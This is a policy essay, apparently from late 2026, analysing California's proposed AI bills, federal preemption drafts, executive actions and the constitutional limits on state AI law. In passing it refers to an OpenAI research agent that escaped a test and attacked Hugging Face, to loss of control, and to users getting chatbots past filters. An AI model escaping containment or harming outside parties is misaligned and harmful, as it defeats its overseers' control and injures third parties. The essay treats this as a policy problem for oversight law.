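Both motives are plausible. OpenAI was already paying for better monitoring, so a law that made its rivals pay too would cost it little. But the monitoring may be worthwhile even if the charge is true, and the attack is good evidence that it is, since OpenAI did not recognise the attack while it was happening. The legislature could reduce the harm to competition by exempting small developers whose models have little ability to hack. It should be warier of exempting a small company that tests a highly capable hacking agent, because an attack does victims just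 as much harm when the agent belongs to a small company.

Microsoft has joined OpenAI in asking for binding rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments will need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The company has also called for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities.

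### AB 1: state evaluators and faster reports

Legislators introduced 21 AI bills on 7 December, including one that would add certain AI agents to the definition of "weapons of mass destruction". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would rewrite SB 53. It would set new reporting deadlines and a test for large developers, according to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). It would also lower the computing threshold, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the bill texts, *RTFB* (2026).

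| | SB 53 today | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million in yearly spending on frontier research and development |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One death or serious injury |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
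| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Outside checks | None required | State-assigned evaluators at large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | The state can suspend a model's training, use or release |

The spending test would bring in well-funded start-ups with few sales, which SB 53's revenue test leaves out of most duties.

AB 1 would also require developers to assess catastrophic risk before they use a frontier model internally and before they release it. SB 53 already makes large developers publish how they assess these risks and summarise the results when they release a model, but it lets them choose their own methods. AB 1 would count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The state would assign the evaluators to work inside large developers, whereas Illinois will let each developer hire its own auditor. An on-site evaluator could notice that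 a test was poorly contained before anything escaped, but a yearly audit would probably miss it.

The bill would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include events like those of summer 2026. This change may matter more than the shorter deadline, because it could cover many of the incidents that OpenAI described to the state only in general terms.

Under AB 1, the California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about one. This is the closest the bill comes to the shutdown rule in SB 1047. SB 1047 required the developer to be able to stop its model, while AB 1 would let an official order the developer to stop it. That official would need enough expertise to act within hours, and a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and banks that rely on the model. An order would also not stop copies of open models that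 people had already downloaded.

Calling one serious injury a catastrophe stretches the word a good deal. The lower figure is easy to defend as a trigger for reports, since a single injury caused by an uncontrolled agent is worth investigating, but it is harder to justify as grounds for suspending a model that millions of people use. The legislature could set separate thresholds for reporting and suspension.

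Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, provided that the legislature fixes its technical problems. He rejects the charge that it would favour the leading companies, arguing that it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because the main restrictions would fall on them. That seems right when they are compared with companies far behind the frontier, but dividing the computing threshold by ten will also cover some companies that are only a little behind.

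### SB 27: limits on AI research by AI

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would restrict how fast the biggest developers can improve their models. It would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year. Lifland and colleagues describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027.

One is a cap on the share of a company's computing power that can go to frontier research, including training, experiments and running agents that do research. The bill leaves the percentage blank. If it were 40%, a company with 100,000 chips could use 40,000 of them for research and would have to use the rest for other work, such as safety or serving customers. Because the cap is a share, the company could double its research by buying another 100,000 chips, as long as it found other work for 60,000 of them.

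The other limit is a waiting period, also of unspecified length, that starts when a developer last changes a model's weights. During this time the developer could sell the model, test it and use it for safety work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. With a 90-day wait, a model finished on 1 May could answer customers' questions the next day but could not help design its successor until 30 July.

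From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could also set other limits on the pace of progress or require a minimum share of computing power for safety. Such steps would require official findings and a review of less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Developers would publish monthly reports on what their models can do, how they divide their computing power, and how much their employees think AI speeds up their work.

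Becker's argument is that self-improving AI could bring "an explosive growth in capabilities" beyond human control, as Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports. Lifland and colleagues agree, and think the bill might, "quite optimistically", buy a year or so for safety research and wider agreements. They have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so their list of weaknesses deserves more attention than their praise:

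- Companies could avoid the waiting period, and perhaps the cap, by doing research with models trained on fewer than 10^25 operations.
- Developers could choose how to measure their own computing power, and would pick the method that made research look smallest.
- Nobody independent would have to verify the reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap began.
- A start-up could use a new model for AI research during the waiting period, and the results might find their way back to the developer.

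The second and third weaknesses are serious together, because for a year and a half the state would enforce a cap on numbers that companies had calculated themselves. Only the Attorney General could sue, for up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue per violation per day, whichever is greater.

A simpler objection to SB 27 is that nobody knows what the right cap would be. The blanks in the bill are understandable in a first draft, but the legislature will have very little data to go on when it fills them in. It could reduce the risk of a bad guess by starting the verified reports first and using them to set the cap. Supporters would answer that there may not be time. Some of them expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers during 2027, and if they are right, a cap set this way would come too late to slow that development.

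### SB 11 and the January session

SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would temporarily halt self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans. The day senators introduced the package, demonstrators at the state Capitol called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

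The effect of a moratorium depends on what "self-improving" means. If the term means AI that does all the research for its successor, a moratorium might not affect anyone's current work. If it includes every agent that writes training code for a person to check, a moratorium would stop work that leading developers do every day. A narrow definition would be easier to accept but harder to enforce, because companies would have to stop at a point that none can identify precisely in advance. AB 1 would add much more on testing and reporting.

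Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking only for themselves, quickly welcomed AB 1 and SB 27. An OpenAI employee known as Roon liked AB 1 but had doubts about capping a share of computing power. The industry has not yet formally responded, but its strong opposition to SB 1047 suggests that its response will be at least partly critical.

Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27 while suing OpenAI. He can reasonably say that he learned from the case what the law lacks, but he is also asking for new powers over the company he is suing.

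None of the three bills is mainly about businesses that use agents. A shop whose agent issues refunds would still have no duty to limit payments or report mistakes.

The legislature returns in January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra replaces Newsom. Becerra has expressed support for new AI rules, according to Focal News. Newsom still calls his 2024 veto "the right decision at the time", but he planned an executive order in his last weeks to speed up the administrative work that new laws would need. SB 27 has the tightest schedule. To take effect by 1 April, it would have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house in California.

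## Whether states or Congress should set the rules

Congress could stop California's new bills from taking effect by passing a law that preempts them. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state rules on building AI models for three years. They never formally introduced it, and in July they replaced its rules for frontier developers with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. But the draft prompted the most detailed debate so far about which state laws Congress should displace and what it should offer in return.

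A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. The federal health privacy rules, for example, set a floor, so states can protect patients more strictly. The draft would set a ceiling on rules for building models, so states could not add to them.

### What the Great American AI Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* borrows its thresholds for frontier models and large developers from California. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework. Any frontier developer with more than $50 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that published its framework 60 days late could owe $60 million.

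The draft covers far more incidents than California's SB 53. A developer would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would have qualified if OpenAI's research model was large enough. Developers would also have to report any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that could include every time a user persuades a chatbot to bypass a filter, so federal officials would probably have to narrow the requirement.

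Large developers would need an audit every six months from an organisation licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. CAISI would set rules on conflicts of interest, receive the audit reports, order extra audits and revoke the licences of poor auditors. The draft authorises $100 million a year for this and CAISI's other work.

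The draft would have auditors judge whether a developer kept its promises, as in Illinois, and also whether its precautions are adequate. It counts precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Auditors would struggle to apply that test because nobody can reliably estimate the benefits or the risk of a new model.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but finds a gap in its enforcement. CAISI could penalise a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or open its files. It is unclear what would happen to a developer that hired an auditor and opened its files, but then ignored the auditor's advice.

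The framework and audit duties would take effect up to a year after the law passed and expire three years after passage, so they would apply for about two years.

### Which state laws it would suspend

The draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before a model is deployed, such as training it, testing it and deciding whether it is safe to release. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, states would keep their general laws, common-law remedies such as negligence claims, and laws on how people use or deploy AI.

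The bipartisan draft would clearly put the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois on hold. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office named two more laws, both from California. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942 deals with watermarks on AI content.

Lawyers and commentators disagree about the draft's effect beyond those five. Bullock expects it to override several laws on AI products, while *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, from the newsletter Out of Control, argues that most of them would remain in force.

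| State law | Would the draft suspend it? |
|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Yes |
| California AB 2013 and part of SB 942 | Yes, according to Trahan's office |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Bullock: almost certainly some of them. Out of Control: perhaps those on training |
| Colorado SB 26-189, on automated decisions | Bullock: almost certainly. Out of Control: not for most of the companies it covers |
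| Texas's ban on developing AI systems to make child abuse material | Bullock: almost certainly. Out of Control: no |
| Idaho's chatbot safety law | Bullock: possibly. Out of Control: no |
| General consumer protection, nuisance and negligence law | No |

Bullock thinks courts would consider what a state law does as well as what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect dictated how slaughterhouses operated, which only federal law could do. Courts might strike down a chatbot law for the same reason if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

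*Out of Control* replies that Bullock keeps leaving out the word "model". The draft defines a model as the trained parameters, which excludes the software built around them. A company that offers a chatbot can usually protect children with filters, age settings and human review, without retraining the model.

That is the better reading of the text. But Bullock points out that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so companies and states might wait years for courts to settle its meaning. Congress could avoid most of that dispute by listing the state laws it wants to suspend.

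*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that states cannot protect workers without regulating development, because the evidence that an algorithm discriminates is often in records that only the model's developer holds. The point about evidence is fair, but the conclusion goes too far. General discrimination law would remain, and a court can order a company to hand over records in a lawsuit. States would, however, lose the power to make developers create and publish such records in advance.

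### Where an agent's duties would fall

The draft would treat the model separately from everything built on it. For an online shop's refund agent, federal law alone would govern how the developer trains and tests the model. States could still regulate the company that connects the model to a payment service and the shop that decides how much the agent may refund. States would therefore still set most duties that affect agents in use, including notices to job applicants and human review of dismissals.

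The draft contains little about agents. It would set up a voluntary testing programme open to companies that sell "AI virtual agents", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Fine-tuning makes it less clear what a state may regulate. Suppose a company retrains a general model on old hiring decisions and sells the result as a recruiting agent. The draft counts fine-tuning as development, so a state probably could not dictate which hiring decisions the company uses for training, but it could probably require a bias test of the finished product.

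Agents that a developer uses only internally are a more serious problem. Under the draft, a frontier model is deployed when its developer makes it available to a third party, so a model that never leaves the company may never count as deployed. The draft would suspend a state law on testing such a model, even though the Hugging Face attack began in a test. California could continue its lawsuit against OpenAI because the suit relies on general laws, but the state could not enforce SB 27's cap on computing power for AI research or AB 1's rules for evaluators inside the labs.

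### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft

The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a narrower limit on the states, which would bar them from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, the limit covers transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and states keep their authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors. Colorado's and Idaho's laws would be much less likely to be preempted under this wording.

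In September, Reuters reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third proposal. The report, summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relied on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Senate draft (September reports) |
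|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same, with more duties for the very largest developers | Design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors, every six months | Independent audits, with ongoing assessment of the very largest developers | Disputed |
| Power to stop a model | No special power | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk | Government can block the release of some unsafe models |
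| State laws displaced | Those on developing models, for three years | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | State AI laws, with no published detail on which |

The Senate draft would impose the heaviest duty. Like the central rule of SB 1047, it would require developers to take adequate precautions, regardless of what they had committed to in their own frameworks. States might accept losing their frontier AI laws in exchange for that duty. They have less reason to accept a broad override of AI laws on hiring or chatbots, because preventing catastrophes doesn't address the harms those laws cover.

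Bullock judged the June draft harmful overall because of its preemption, but Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* quotes him calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Trahan's office selected the quotations, so they are a poor guide to general opinion. Still, Bullock's change of mind suggests that much of the opposition was to the breadth of the preemption.

The same collection includes a remaining objection from AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing. It wants the sponsors to make sure that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Under the June draft, developers would have had up to a year to publish their first federal frameworks, and the sponsors' summary mentions no delay in suspending the state laws. So for some months, large developers might have had no binding duty to publish or follow a framework.

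### What the President has done without Congress

Congress had already rejected a much broader plan in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill the House had passed. The White House then tried and failed to add a ban to a defence bill, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026).

Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes President Trump's demand in November 2025 for "one Federal Standard" instead of "50 State Regulatory Regimes". In December, Trump signed an order to pursue that goal. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

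An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Trump's has not removed any of the three frontier laws. New York and Illinois completed theirs after he signed it. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act, but that law was already in trouble, so it is hard to tell how much the order influenced the repeal.

The administration itself has also begun to restrict models. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which federal agencies review advanced models for their hacking abilities. According to Bullock, the government used export controls on 12 June to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public.

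Whatever its merits, that decision is a good argument for legislation. Export controls were not written with AI models in mind, and Anthropic had no hearing before it lost the right to sell its product. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer facing an emergency order could seek a quick hearing at which the Commerce Department would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. The Act would also bar any other federal official from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

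### How far a state's law can reach

The most often proposed basis for challenging a state AI law in court is the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts also read the clause as limiting what states can do when Congress has not acted.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from outside the state. The Court held that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how companies behave in other states. A law can still fail if it favours local businesses, or if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. States also have little power over transactions that take place entirely outside their borders.

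Suppose a developer trains a frontier model in Texas and sells access to it in New York. After *Ross*, New York can probably require the developer to publish a framework and report incidents, since the developer chose to do business there. New York would have a much weaker case for ordering the developer to stop an internal experiment in Texas on a model that no New Yorker could use. California is better placed to regulate such experiments because many leading developers are based there.

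The same logic makes it hard to challenge the existing frontier laws under the Commerce Clause. They apply equally to local and out-of-state companies, and publishing a document costs little compared with training a frontier model. Challengers may have a better chance with a free speech objection to some of the disclosure duties.

None of these limits applies to Congress, which plainly has the power to regulate products sold in every state. That is one reason preemption supporters need a statute.

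### Whether there is a patchwork

The most common argument for a single federal rule is that companies should not have to follow many conflicting ones. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development* quotes the sponsors as wanting to spare innovators from having "to navigate dozens of legal regimes". Frontier developers currently face three such regimes, which use the same thresholds and list of incidents.

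All three states also anticipated a federal law. According to Morrison Foerster, a state agency can recognise a federal standard that is about as strict as the state's own, or stricter. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard instead. A developer that breaks that standard also breaks state law, so the state can still punish it.

In California and New York, these clauses cover only reports of critical safety incidents, while in Illinois they also cover safety frameworks and audits. Each state decides which federal standards qualify, so a hostile state agency could refuse to recognise any.

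Suppose Congress passed the June draft's 15-day deadline for incident reports but left state laws in place. California could easily accept it, because the state's own deadline is 15 days and the federal list of incidents is broader. New York and Illinois, which allow only 72 hours, would have good reason to refuse. A developer would then send one report to those states within 72 hours and reuse it for the federal government. This would be a small nuisance for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

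The rules differ much more for businesses that use agents. An employer that recruits in several cities may have to offer an opt-out in Los Angeles, avoid using ZIP codes in Chicago and commission a bias audit in New York City. The sponsors of the June draft intended to keep such laws, even though the case for uniformity is stronger for these laws than for those the draft would certainly suspend.

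### Federal expertise and state experiments

Expertise is a better argument for federal rules than uniformity is. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the staff, experience and security role to oversee the most dangerous models, and that it needs to start building this capacity now.

His best example is auditing. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and the law does not explicitly let the state write detailed rules for auditors. Auditors may therefore compete to be the least demanding. CAISI could prevent this by refusing or revoking licences. Commerce could also set minimum standards for safety frameworks, which California cannot do under SB 53. According to Bullock, xAI complies with that law by publishing a framework whose description of its precautions is only cursory and general.

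But Congress could give CAISI all these powers without suspending any state law. They are paired with preemption for political reasons, since Obernolte had long sought preemption and Trahan wanted more oversight. A federal regime also depends on who runs it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, and under a federal ceiling the states could not make up for a department that did little.

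Three states passed frontier laws within about ten months, while Congress passed none. States have also tried different ideas, including the 72-hour deadline in New York and the audits in Illinois. Virginia is studying a licensing system for auditors, and Trahan writes that California will soon certify independent evaluators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls the states "laboratories of democracy" for this reason. Congress has already drawn on the states' work, since parts of the June draft copy SB 53 almost word for word.

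Comparing states to laboratories has a limit, because a developer is unlikely to train one model for California and another for Ohio. A strict rule in California can change the product everywhere, including in states whose voters had no say in it. *Out of Control* objects to letting states set national policy this way. Congress can correct the problem by passing a national rule, but the objection is a poor reason to suspend state laws before a working replacement exists.

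More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states made a similar point in a June letter, quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). They complained that the draft would override state laws without a federal framework to replace them. The complaint does not fairly describe the draft's rules for frontier developers, which are in some ways stricter than the states' own. But it is accurate for AB 2013, California's rule on training data, which the draft would suspend without imposing a comparable requirement.

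It is also accurate for laws that states have not yet written. If the June draft had taken effect in January 2027, states could not have responded to a new danger in model development until January 2030. Although three years is a short time for a federal statute to last, AI changes a great deal in that time.

Congress could keep most of the benefits of both state and federal regulation by suspending each state duty only when its federal counterpart is in force. For example, it could suspend state audit requirements once CAISI has licensed enough auditors, while leaving states free to regulate risks that the federal law does not cover. Until then, developers would have some duplicate paperwork.

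### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The morning after, Hashim (2026) estimated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they could hold 56 Senate seats and up to 261 House seats, and concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that the party is preparing many AI bills.

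Democrats will still need Republican votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto. On Hashim's figures, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted in favour. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate. The obvious concession to offer Republicans is some limit on state laws, so the elections have probably reduced how much preemption Congress would accept but not ended negotiations over it.

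Trahan's position has changed. Her June draft would have suspended the frontier laws in California and New York and put federal rules in their place, but in her December essay she warned that the administration's efforts would have "erased" those laws. She is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest labs, require developers to report near misses, and let the government order specific corrections or pause a model if its developer fails to reduce a catastrophic risk. The reporting requirement would fill the largest gap in California's current law.

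She will have to start again in the new Congress, because unpassed bills lapse when the current one ends on 3 January. Thune and Cruz will also lose their posts as majority leader and committee chair, so the future of the Senate draft is uncertain.

Developers cannot wait for the outcome, because New York's frontier law takes effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises developers to expect more congressional inquiries and to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, some of whom are new.
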